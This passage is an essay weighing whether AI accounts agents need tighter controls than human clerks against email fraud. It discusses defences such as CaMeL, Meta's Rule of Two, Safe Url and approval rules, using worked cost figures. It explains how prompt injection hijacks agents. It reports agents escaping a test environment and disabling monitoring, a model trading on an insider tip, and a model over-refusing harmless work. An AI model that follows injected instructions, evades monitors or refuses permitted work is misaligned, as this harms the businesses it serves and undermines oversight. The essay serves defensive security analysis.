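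A town can protect its reservoir by fencing it in or by trying to catch and fine polluters. Shavell favours the fence if polluters are hard to catch or too poor for a fine to deter them. In his example, an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act does more harm than good. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters them only if they have at least 500 to lose, because 10% × 500 = 50. If they are certain to be fined for the act itself, having 50 to lose is enough. An agent instance that stops running in a few minutes has nothing to lose either way, so the company has to prevent the act.

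The choice also depends on who knows more about the danger. Shavell thinks the state should usually wait and impose sanctions for harm if the people who act know more than it does. If the state knows more, for example that an insecticide causes cancer, he thinks it should intervene early. The same reasoning applies within a company. The clerk knows how the supplier's bookkeeper usually behaves, and a system that took every decision away from her would waste that knowledge. An AI instance with no record of past dealings may have little more information than the payment system, so the company loses less by letting the payment system decide. There is more reason to give discretion to an agent with a reliable history of each supplier.

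Prevention can also be too expensive. Shavell imagines a police officer sitting beside every driver to stop bad turns and speeding, and calls the cost absurd. Software such as Claude Code's automatic check makes similar supervision affordable for agents.

Shavell observes that safety regulators concentrate on what they can judge confidently and inspect cheaply. They make hotels install sprinklers but don't usually limit how much wood a hotel may keep in the basement. A company can likewise decide in advance that its agent's large payments to new accounts must wait for confirmation, but it can't write a rule that recognises every dishonest email.

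### What an injection can and cannot override

Agents have equivalents of some of the restraints on human insiders. Penalties lowered prices in Garra's simulated market, training makes models harder to hijack, and a company can give its agent someone to consult. In their January essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan call the missing interruption reflex an engineering deficiency, so developers may be able to supply that too. The best equivalents so far are for suspicion and consultation. Reputation, liability and fear of punishment mostly act on the companies behind an agent, before the fraudster's email arrives.

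It is harder to dispute that a prompt injection can override the substitutes inside the model. A fraudster's email reaches the model as text, just as the company's warnings and the agent's notes do. Schneier and Raghavan say nobody knows whether a language model that receives trusted commands and untrusted material through the same channel can be immune to injection.

A con artist's words also affect the clerk's judgement, but they don't reach all of her defences. A convincing story may quiet her suspicion, but the colleague opposite can still mention Monday's phone call, and she will still be reprimanded if she fails to ring the supplier. If she had three independent defences that each stopped 40% of the frauds reaching them, about 22% of frauds would get past all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An injection that replaces the agent's task can disable its warnings, habits and notes together. Current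 models resist most injections, but once one succeeds, little inside the model may be left to stop the payment.

An architectural limit avoids this problem if the mechanism that enforces it can't be persuaded to make exceptions. Lampson's list of vulnerabilities includes people or programs that give bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", and he adds that the deception can pass through several gullible programs in a row. For example, a hijacked accounts agent could ask a second agent with more access to make the payment. In Anthropic's shop, forged board papers defeated an approval rule because another model, acting as manager, enforced the rule and accepted the papers. Forged papers would not affect a payment system that refuses all transfers above £5,000.

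Limits can still fail. Lampson argues that secure systems are complicated and therefore imperfect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was meant to be an architectural limit. Agents that are good at finding software weaknesses are the hardest to contain with such limits. An accounts agent that can only read emails and submit payment requests has far fewer ways around them.

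A limit also doesn't prevent harm within what it allows. A payment system that checks who made a request will accept one from a hijacked agent, because the request does come from that agent. OpenAI describes such attacks as combining a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, with a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A payment cap makes the sink less dangerous but doesn't affect the source. OpenAI uses both kinds of protection. It says that ChatGPT's training makes it refuse most known attacks that try to extract private information, and that if the model doesn't refuse, a separate system can block the transmission or ask the user about it.

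The argument also needs an assumption that its five steps leave out. An agent with none of the restraints could still lose less money than the clerk if it were much harder to fool or if fraudsters attacked it much less often.

### The clerk and the agent in figures

The following figures are invented, but they show how the parts of the argument fit together. The expected loss in a year is:

n × f × (1 − s) × H

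Here n is the number of fraud attempts, f is the share that fool the clerk or agent, s is the share of those that a second thought or a colleague stops before any money leaves, and H is the loss from each successful fraud.

| Case | n | f | s | H | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 200 | 5% | 80% | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Agent | 200 | 1% | 0% | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Agent, with more attempts | 2,000 | 1% | 0% | £50,000 | £1,000,000 |
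| Agent, with more attempts and a cap | 2,000 | 1% | 0% | £5,000 | £100,000 |

The clerk accepts ten false emails a year, but the clerk has second thoughts or a colleague steps in before eight of the payments go out. The agent accepts only two, but nothing stops those payments, so each makes two false payments a year. Because the agent is five times harder to fool, which exactly makes up for the missing restraints, it needs no tighter limit than the clerk.

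The balance changes if fraudsters make more attempts on the agent. When an email fails to fool the clerk, it may alert the whole office, and she may report it to the police. If nobody reads the agent's records, a failed attempt on the agent may have no consequences for the fraudster, who can send another version the next day or have a program write hundreds. At 2,000 attempts a year, 20 succeed and the company loses £1 million. Without a better model or fewer attempts, the company has to cut the loss per fraud to £100,000 ÷ 20 = £5,000 to bring the annual loss back to the clerk's £100,000.

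The cap has to cover the total paid to a new account, because otherwise a fraudster who has hijacked the agent can ask for ten payments of £5,000.

The result depends heavily on the tenfold rise in attempts. If the clerk also received 2,000 false emails a year and kept reacting the same way, her losses would reach £1 million too. But that is about eight every working day, and she would surely stop treating changes of bank details as routine long before the end of the year. Assuming that attackers ignore failure therefore also means assuming that nobody at the company responds to the agent's failed frauds.

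Lampson describes practical security as balancing the cost of protection against the expected loss, which gives the company another way to choose a limit besides matching the clerk's losses. The £5,000 cap saves £900,000 a year when applied to the agent. Applied to the clerk, it would save £90,000 by cutting her losses from £100,000 to £10,000. If the extra approvals and delays cost the company £300,000 a year, the cap is worth having only for the agent. If they cost £30,000, the company should have capped the clerk's payments already. Schneier and Raghavan suggest, without proof, that an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. A cap does give up some speed, because large payments must wait for a person.

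Companies may be slow to tighten access even when it would be worthwhile. Lampson points out that too little access stops people from working, so it gets attention at once, while too much goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. An agent that could safely make £5,000 payments may therefore keep the clerk's £50,000 limit because nobody complained.

### Restrained people still pay fraudsters

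Business email compromise closely resembles the clerk's case, and the people it deceives have jobs and reputations to lose. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims made 24,768 complaints about it in 2025 and reported losing $3.05 billion, 15% of the money lost across all complaints. If people under these restraints still lose this much, the restraints may be worth less than the argument assumes.

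The losses are growing too. Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) reports 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion in losses for the previous year. Complaints rose about 16% between the two years. But complaints about all internet crime rose 17%, from the 859,532 given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so some of the increase may reflect more reporting.

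These figures count only reported frauds. They leave out the emails that a doubtful clerk deleted and the payments that a colleague stopped, so they can't show how much worse the losses would be without restraints. They do suggest that assuming restraints stop four frauds in five may be too generous. If doubts and colleagues stopped only one in five, the clerk would lose £400,000 a year. The agent, facing 2,000 attempts, would still lose £1 million, and a £20,000 cap would match its losses to hers. Even if the restraints stopped nothing, she would lose £500,000 and the matching cap would be £25,000, half the size of the payments in the example.

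As long as the agent faces many more attempts than people do, this objection changes only how much tighter the agent's limits should be. That may become less true if people also face more attempts. The FBI linked 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI in 2025, and a fraudster who can generate convincing emails with little effort can send them to clerks as easily as to agents. The $3 billion is also a good reason to put tighter limits on people.

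### Controls that already expect deception

A company with sensible controls, like OpenAI's imaginary shop, already expects outsiders to lie to its staff. On this view, an agent needs the controls that a good employer would already have.

An employer that sets a cap expects some deception, but the level it chooses also depends on how much it expects. The shop's £100 refund cap offers much less protection if a phrase that fools its agent spreads online, because many people can then use it.

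Other controls seem independent of the person doing the job but depend on people who are restrained by deterrence and accountability. An approval is useful only if the approver looks at the documents, and Baltimore's fraudster got past three employees who did not. If a company replaces two human approvers with two instances of the same model, it can lose most of the benefit of requiring two approvals, because both instances may fall for the same email.

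The objection is strongest where a control needs nobody's judgement. A bank might, for example, refuse any transfer in which the account holder's name doesn't match the supplier's. A mismatch like this exposed the Baltimore fraud, but only after the city had paid. If such a check stopped nearly every false payment, H would be close to zero for both the clerk and the agent, and the agent would need no tighter limit. This limits the conclusion to jobs where the existing controls rely on somebody paying attention. The Baltimore case suggests that such jobs are common, but one case isn't enough to tell how common they are.

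### An insider without debts or grudges

Some insiders do harm on purpose. Lampson remarks that the easiest way to break into a system is very often to bribe an insider. An accounts agent has no use for a bribe, has no debts and can't resent a missed promotion. The Ponemon Institute estimates that malicious insiders cause 27% of incidents, which suggests that the absence of these motives is a substantial advantage, at least among the companies it studied.

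Suppose the example also includes a 2% chance each year that the clerk will invent a supplier and steal £1 million. This raises her expected loss by £20,000, to £120,000. At 200 attempts a year, the agent's expected loss is now £20,000 lower than hers. At 2,000 attempts, the agent's expected loss is still £1 million, and the cap that would reduce it to the clerk's level rises from £5,000 to £6,000.

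The effect is small because the agent reads emails from outsiders, and an outsider who hijacks it can use it to steal even if the agent has no desire for money. A disloyal employee could also plant an injection in a file that the agent reads, and might be more willing to risk that than to steal under his own name. Misaligned models could do harm without any human motive. In a simulation, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip although it had no money of its own to gain.

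The objection matters more for jobs in which outsiders can't write anything the agent reads. If an agent only compares the company's own ledgers, theft by staff may be the main danger, and the company might reasonably give the agent more freedom than a person. Such jobs are rarer than they look. An agent that compares the ledgers with bank statements also reads payment references, and anyone who sends the company a penny can write a short one. So the agent's lack of human motives weakens the case for tighter limits when it deals only with trusted material. For other agents, it affects only how tight the limit should be.

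### Watching every payment

A company can record everything its agent does, which few employers would try with a clerk. Masley's case for holding computers accountable relies on such records and on the ability to correct the model. Perhaps complete monitoring makes up for the agent not fearing punishment.

Whether monitoring changes the comparison between the agent and the clerk depends on when somebody acts on what the monitor finds. If the company finds the agent's false payment a week later, it may recover some of the money, as Baltimore did, but it could do the same after a mistake by the clerk. Reviewing payments afterward reduces both losses and leaves the comparison much the same.

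A monitor that can hold a payment before the money leaves does more. If it stops 80% of the payments the fraudster talks the agent into, s rises from 0 to 80%. The agent that faces 2,000 attempts then loses £200,000 a year, and the cap that matches the clerk is £25,000 instead of £5,000. But most clerks don't have a monitor watching every action, and if the agent can't persuade the monitor or switch it off, the monitor is itself an architectural limit that replaces part of the cap.

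Monitoring can also reduce the number of attempts. If somebody notices the first 20 failed emails, warns the suppliers and blocks the sender, the fraudster may give up before he has sent 2,000. In the example, a company that brought the number back down to 200 would need no tighter cap, but this only works if the monitor recognises failed attempts and a person responds quickly.

A monitor also has to be protected from the agent, unlike the monitoring that OpenAI's internal agents were able to disable. An accounts agent has less opportunity to disable a monitor that runs on a system it can't access.

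### If agents become very hard to fool

The most serious objection is that models are getting better at resisting injections. The clerk and her colleagues let through two frauds a year. An agent that faces 2,000 attempts would match them if it accepted 0.1% of those attempts, and it could then safely have the same limits as the clerk. If it accepted a smaller share, its limits could be looser. In OpenAI's own tests, 0.21% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded, which is already only about twice the 0.1% rate.

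This objection could overturn the case for tighter limits, while the FBI's figures could only change its strength. The missing restraints justify tighter limits only while agents are too unreliable to do without them.

The test figures don't settle the question, because attackers who adapt succeed much more often than the fixed attacks in many tests. Also, f includes plain lies, which can fool even a model that resists every injection.

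Uncertainty about the rate can also justify a lower cap. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent accepts 0.1% of false requests and a 10% chance that a weakness in the model lets attackers succeed 5% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, nearly six times the most likely rate. At 2,000 attempts, the expected loss is £590,000 a year, and the cap that matches the clerk is about £8,500. About 85% of the expected loss comes from the less likely case.

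Better average scores would therefore do little for this company unless they also made a hidden weakness less likely. It would learn more by paying someone to attack its accounts agent for a month, using lies as well as prompt injections, before deciding whether to raise the cap.

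## Limits that do the work of each restraint

A payment cap replaces only part of what restrained the clerk. She also became more wary of some senders than others, asked colleagues, and put her name to what she approved. A company can build limits that serve the same purposes, but each one leaves gaps and costs money, takes time or reduces how much work the agent finishes.

### Punishment: taking away the ability

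Fear of punishment restrains people who are able to do harm, and the most direct substitute for it is to remove that ability. Security engineers start from least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The accounts agent has to read invoices, look up orders and suppliers, and queue payments. It doesn't have to edit supplier records or see the payroll, so the company gives it a login that can do neither. The payment system also caps how much the agent can send and how often.

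Limiting how often an agent can pay matters as much as limiting the amount. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out, for each agent, the most consequential thing it can complete before someone or something else makes an independent decision. If payments are capped at £5,000 for each new account, the most an agent can send to new accounts is £5,000 times the number it can pay. If the system also limits total payments to unconfirmed accounts to £10,000 a month, hijacked instances can send those accounts at most £120,000 a year, however many fraudulent emails succeed.

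An act can be harmful without breaking any limit. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. An employee would notice the new commitment and ask someone, and ordinary software would stop because no rule covers it. OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's permission to its task, such as paying invoices that match an order, and to require separate approval for anything else.

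Even so, a limit stops only what somebody thought to write down. The clerk, however, knows she will be in trouble for anything that plainly harms her employer, even if no manager foresaw it.

### Reputation: permissions that grow and expire

A clerk with a good record may get a higher spending limit. A company can do the same for an agent, provided it decides in advance what counts as a good record. The accounts agent's permissions might grow like this:

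| Stage | What the agent may do alone | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose payments, which a person sends | 300 proposals without a serious error |
| 2 | Pay known accounts up to £1,000 | Three more months without a serious error, and a test by hired attackers |
| 3 | Pay known accounts up to £5,000 | No further stage |

If the agent made serious errors on 1% of proposals, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 without one (0.99³⁰⁰). A clean record of that length is therefore fair evidence that its error rate on ordinary invoices is below 1%. Equally strong evidence for a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 proposals. A small company that pays 50 invoices a month would need six months to finish even the first stage.

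The record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a fraudster's email, so the second stage ends with a simulated attack and the third has a ceiling. The record also applies only to one combination of model, instructions and tools. OpenAI advises companies to review an agent again whenever it gains new tools, data or autonomy, or starts running in a different environment. In this example, the agent would return to the first stage after any such change.

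Permissions should also expire, so that they can't be misused a year later when everyone has forgotten them. OpenAI prefers time-limited permissions to permanent ones, and favors short-lived credentials that work for only one task. Ending an agent's access early requires both stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel credentials it has already passed to another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

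### Suspicion: the Agents Rule of Two

The clerk is suspicious of particular messages, but a system can use the cruder and more dependable rule of treating everything from an outside source as suspect, however harmless it looks.

In October 2025 Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applied this idea to whole sessions, meaning runs in which the model works from one continuous body of text. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

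- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state, for example by altering a record, or communicate externally.

Meta says that an agent should have no more than two of these in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

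The reasoning is that the worst attacks need all three. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an email assistant to collect the private contents of its user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the attacker's instruction never reaches it. If it has no access to the real inbox, it has no private data to steal. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the attacker doesn't receive the data. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it may browse the internet first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

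An accounts agent that changes suppliers' bank details has all three properties, since it reads outsiders' emails, sees the supplier file and alters it. It could not do its job without the emails or the supplier file. The company can more easily remove the third property by having the agent prepare each change for a person to make.

Meta's rule draws on the Chrome browser team's rule for handling untrustworthy input and on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) noted that his trifecta covered only data theft, and that Meta had improved on it by including changes of state. He called Meta's rule the best practical advice available while no defence against prompt injection is reliable.

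He soon objected, however, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", although an agent with both can do damage without seeing any private data. One of the rule's designers accepted the criticism, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The designer added that the second property includes any system that matters, private or not, and that the rule is a minimum and does not make an agent secure.

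Other developers objected that the most useful agents need all three properties, so the rule would require a person to approve everything, which leads to approval fatigue. Meta concedes that the rule suits background tasks poorly for this reason, and it is studying whether oversight agents could do the approving. That would again leave a model to decide whether an action is safe.

A further objection is that untrusted content can carry over between sessions. If an agent reads a stranger's email and then writes a note, the note is as untrustworthy as the email, and a fresh session that reads the note is exposed to the same risk. To deal with this, a system has to track individual pieces of data.

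### Suspicion: CaMeL and the labels on data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", attaches labels called capabilities to pieces of data, recording where each piece came from and who may see it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces it to a design he proposed in 2023, which split an assistant into two models. A privileged model could use tools but never read untrusted text, and a quarantined model read the text but had no tools.

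CaMeL works in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan for it, as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. It has not read any emails or files at this point.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan line by line. When a line fetches an email, the interpreter stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
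3. When the plan needs a fact from the email, the quarantined model reads the text and returns the fact in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers. An address taken from an untrusted email is untrusted, and so is anything derived from that address.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It then allows the action, refuses it, or asks the user.

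The first three steps stop an email from adding actions to the plan. The labels deal with a weakness that DeepMind found in Willison's design. In DeepMind's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in meeting notes. If someone has tampered with the notes, the plan is still correct but the document goes to the wrong person. CaMeL labels the address as untrusted, so the interpreter can pause for confirmation before sending anything.

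*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that fits the bank-details email almost exactly: never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. The fraudster's account number comes from his email, so the rule blocks the payment, however convincing the email is. But genuine invoices also arrive by email, so to pay them under this rule, a company has to take the account number from its own supplier file and the amount from its own purchase order. The rule is practical only where the company has its own trustworthy record of both.

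CaMeL doesn't check whether data is true. An untrusted email can't add a step to the plan, but it can affect which of the plan's existing steps run, and it can put false statements into a summary that a manager reads. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. DeepMind's paper says this burden is one reason prompt injection remains only partly solved. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds such policies hard to think through.

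### How much work CaMeL leaves undone

Researchers test designs like this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. DeepMind said CaMeL "effectively solves" it. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either CaMeL or the researchers' extension of it. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks, even though there was no attack. The experiment didn't include a run without CaMeL, so it's unclear how many of the failures were due to the model itself.

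Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using five models and 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent hands professional work to four specialists. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The share fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

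They measured security on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, with 949 attempted attacks per model. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

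The remaining successful attacks all occurred where one agent passed work to another and the distinction between instructions and data was lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version, multi-CaMeL, that keeps the two in separate channels when agents communicate. No attack succeeded against it, but it lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

In practice, the system would probably fail at more legitimate tasks than these figures suggest, because the researchers tested only the fixed plan, with the policies on data switched off. An accounts office would need those policies, and each one could cause the system to refuse more legitimate tasks. The researchers also had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because a model that plans before it sees any data needs to know what form the data will take.

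### Suspicion: Safe Url

OpenAI's Safe Url has the narrower job of checking outgoing information. A web address can contain data as well as a destination. In OpenAI's example, a link to a car search includes the fact that the user lives in London. If an attacker gets an agent to open a link to his own website that contains private information, he can read that information in the site's records, and the user may never notice.

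OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard that uses an index of public web addresses, compiled by a program with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens a link, the system checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the address existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent may open it. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and lets them decide.

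OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but found this inadequate, partly because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. The index has a similar drawback on a smaller scale, because some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them and the user then has to confirm every link to them. Safe Url is meant only to keep the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself, and it doesn't check whether a page is trustworthy.

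The same principle would work well for payments. The supplier file can serve as the index, so the agent pays automatically only into accounts the company verified before the email arrived.

### Consultation: an approval that the system demands

A payment system that holds every change of bank details until a named colleague approves it protects the company even if the agent doesn't notice anything odd. The company can also have the system hold other actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as a first payment to a new account.

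OpenAI's August guide suggests putting such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system should enforce payment rules. It also says reviewers should see the proposed effect and destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For the clerk's supplier, the approval screen would show the old and new account numbers, the £50,000 due on Friday, and that the new number came from an email.

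A second model can flag doubtful cases, but OpenAI says such a check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

Nikolaou and colleagues show how a system can enforce the order of events. Their program, CaMeLoT, checks a CaMeL plan before it runs. It can apply a rule such as "no isolation of a computer without prior human approval", and it returns faulty plans to the model for repair. In one test, a user told a security agent that a colleague had warned him by phone about a compromised computer, that time was short, and that the agent should skip the approval. The model wrote a plan without the approval step, and CaMeLoT rejected it. CaMeL alone allowed the plan, as the researchers expected, because its rules check each action separately. An accounts office could use the same kind of rule to require a recorded call before any change of bank details.

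A rule that requires human approval for listed actions covers only those actions, while a clerk can ask about anything. It also can't make the reviewer pay attention. Approval of an outgoing message comes too late if the agent has already done harm through what it read or passed on by another permitted route. OpenAI's guide also mentions this last weakness.

### Liability: a named owner for every action

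Logs can partly replace the clerk's name on the approval. OpenAI's guide says a company should be able to show under whose authority an agent did any piece of work. This requires giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's login and linking each task to the person or system that started it. The log then records the tool the agent used, the destination, any approvals, and what changed. An inventory lists an accountable owner for every agent.

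Besides serving as evidence in court, such records let the company find other victims of the same deception. If one request contains a false bank account, searching for that account can reveal the instance that accepted an identical email an hour earlier.

However, a log by itself does not prevent harmful actions. Logging works more like liability if the system refuses any action that lacks a current owner. An agent whose owner has left the company would then stop working until somebody else took responsibility for it. The owner also needs the authority and time to restrict the agent, since otherwise the company has only chosen someone to blame. Detailed logs also create a risk, because they may contain the private data that the other limits protect. OpenAI advises logging references and decisions and leaving out sensitive content where possible.

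### The bank-details email again

With these limits in place, the company can assume the worst case, in which the instance that opens the fraudster's email on Wednesday adopts his instructions completely.

1. The instance tries to change the supplier's bank details. Its login allows it to propose a change but not to make one, so the record stays as it was.
2. It tries to send Friday's £50,000 straight to the new account. The payment system takes account numbers only from the supplier file, and refuses.
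3. It proposes the change, adding that the supplier has confirmed it by telephone. The system notes that the account number came from an email and holds the proposal for the payments manager, whatever the agent has written.
4. The manager rings the supplier on the old number. The bookkeeper knows nothing about a new bank, and the manager rejects the change.

The second step stops the payment and the fourth ends the fraud, and no step relies on the agent becoming suspicious. If the manager approves the change without ringing, the company loses £5,000 instead of £50,000, because payments to a new account are capped at £5,000 until someone has confirmed it.

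A supplier's telephone number needs the same protection as its account number. In Baltimore the fraudster changed the supplier's contact details before asking for new bank details, so a call to the number on file might have reached him.

Other frauds would still succeed. If the company lets its agent pay small invoices without a matching order, a false invoice for £900 may go through, and two a month would cost £21,600 a year. The company could require an order for everything, but staff would then have to raise one for every taxi and box of sandwiches. A genuine supplier that bills for 120 hours after working 100 also passes every check, because its account is real and its invoice matches an order. A clerk who remembers that the job finished early could notice the overbilling, but these limits can't catch it. Clerks would miss some of these frauds too, and most are small enough for the company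 to absorb and correct.

### The argument over the cost

In their January essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan call the choice between speed, intelligence and security a trilemma. The limits in the accounts office reduce speed, as any cap does, and they reduce intelligence because the agent can't use its judgement about a plausible explanation for a new account.

Researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). They consider the gain in security worth the loss of usefulness.

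A developer gives up much more by accepting such limits when its product is an agent that can do arbitrary tasks. OpenAI built the agent in ChatGPT Atlas to click and type in the user's own browser as the user would, so it reads strangers' pages, has access to private accounts and can act on them. Under the Rule of Two it would need constant supervision. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an alternative in which the company uses automated attackers to find weaknesses and patches them before criminals exploit them. In ChatGPT, OpenAI supplements the model's training with Safe Url and requests for confirmation.

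Willison objects to relying on training because attackers look for whatever still works. He says a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failure in application security, and he values CaMeL because it offers a guarantee. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) also calls CaMeL an important advance.

The experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues support both sides. CaMeL reduced task completion least for the strongest models, which suggests that the trilemma weakens as models improve and is not a fixed law. But the measured benefit also shrank, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. On this benchmark, CaMeL therefore reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed without preventing any attacks. The researchers caution that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune to stronger, adaptive attacks.

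Training can also make a model less useful. Fable 5 often refused harmless work on the same benchmark, with refusals in 52 of 97 tasks. The researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. Trained caution can therefore block legitimate work just as a policy can, but nobody can open the model and correct the rule.

The disagreement is mostly about general-purpose agents. In its August guide for companies, OpenAI itself calls instructions a weak defence on their own and recommends independent checks before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. An accounts agent has a short list of tasks, so the company loses little by confining it to them. If it handles 12,000 invoices a year and the limits leave an extra 13.4% of them unfinished, as with the strongest models on AssetOpsBench, people have to deal with about 1,600 more. At £5 each, that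 costs £8,000 a year, far less than the £100,000 the agent still lost with a £5,000 cap in the earlier example. The estimate is rough because paying invoices is not like the benchmark's tasks. It also assumes that the agent hands over what it can't finish, and completing the wrong payments instead would cost a good deal more.

A personal assistant that books travel, answers email and shops for its user has no such short list. Its developer either has it ask for confirmation so often that people stop reading the requests, or accepts that some attacks will succeed.

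### What official bodies recommend

Government advice leans towards limits. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to reduce the damage a successful attack can do, using safeguards that don't depend on a language model.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the principle of "zero trust" in 2020, without AI agents in mind. A zero-trust system doesn't trust a user or program merely because it is inside the company's network. It decides on each access request separately and grants only as much access as the task needs. OpenAI lists NIST's document among the frameworks behind its own guide, and says many of these frameworks are still being adapted to agents. NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. It runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative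 with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the center has published a summary of responses to a request for information on agent security.
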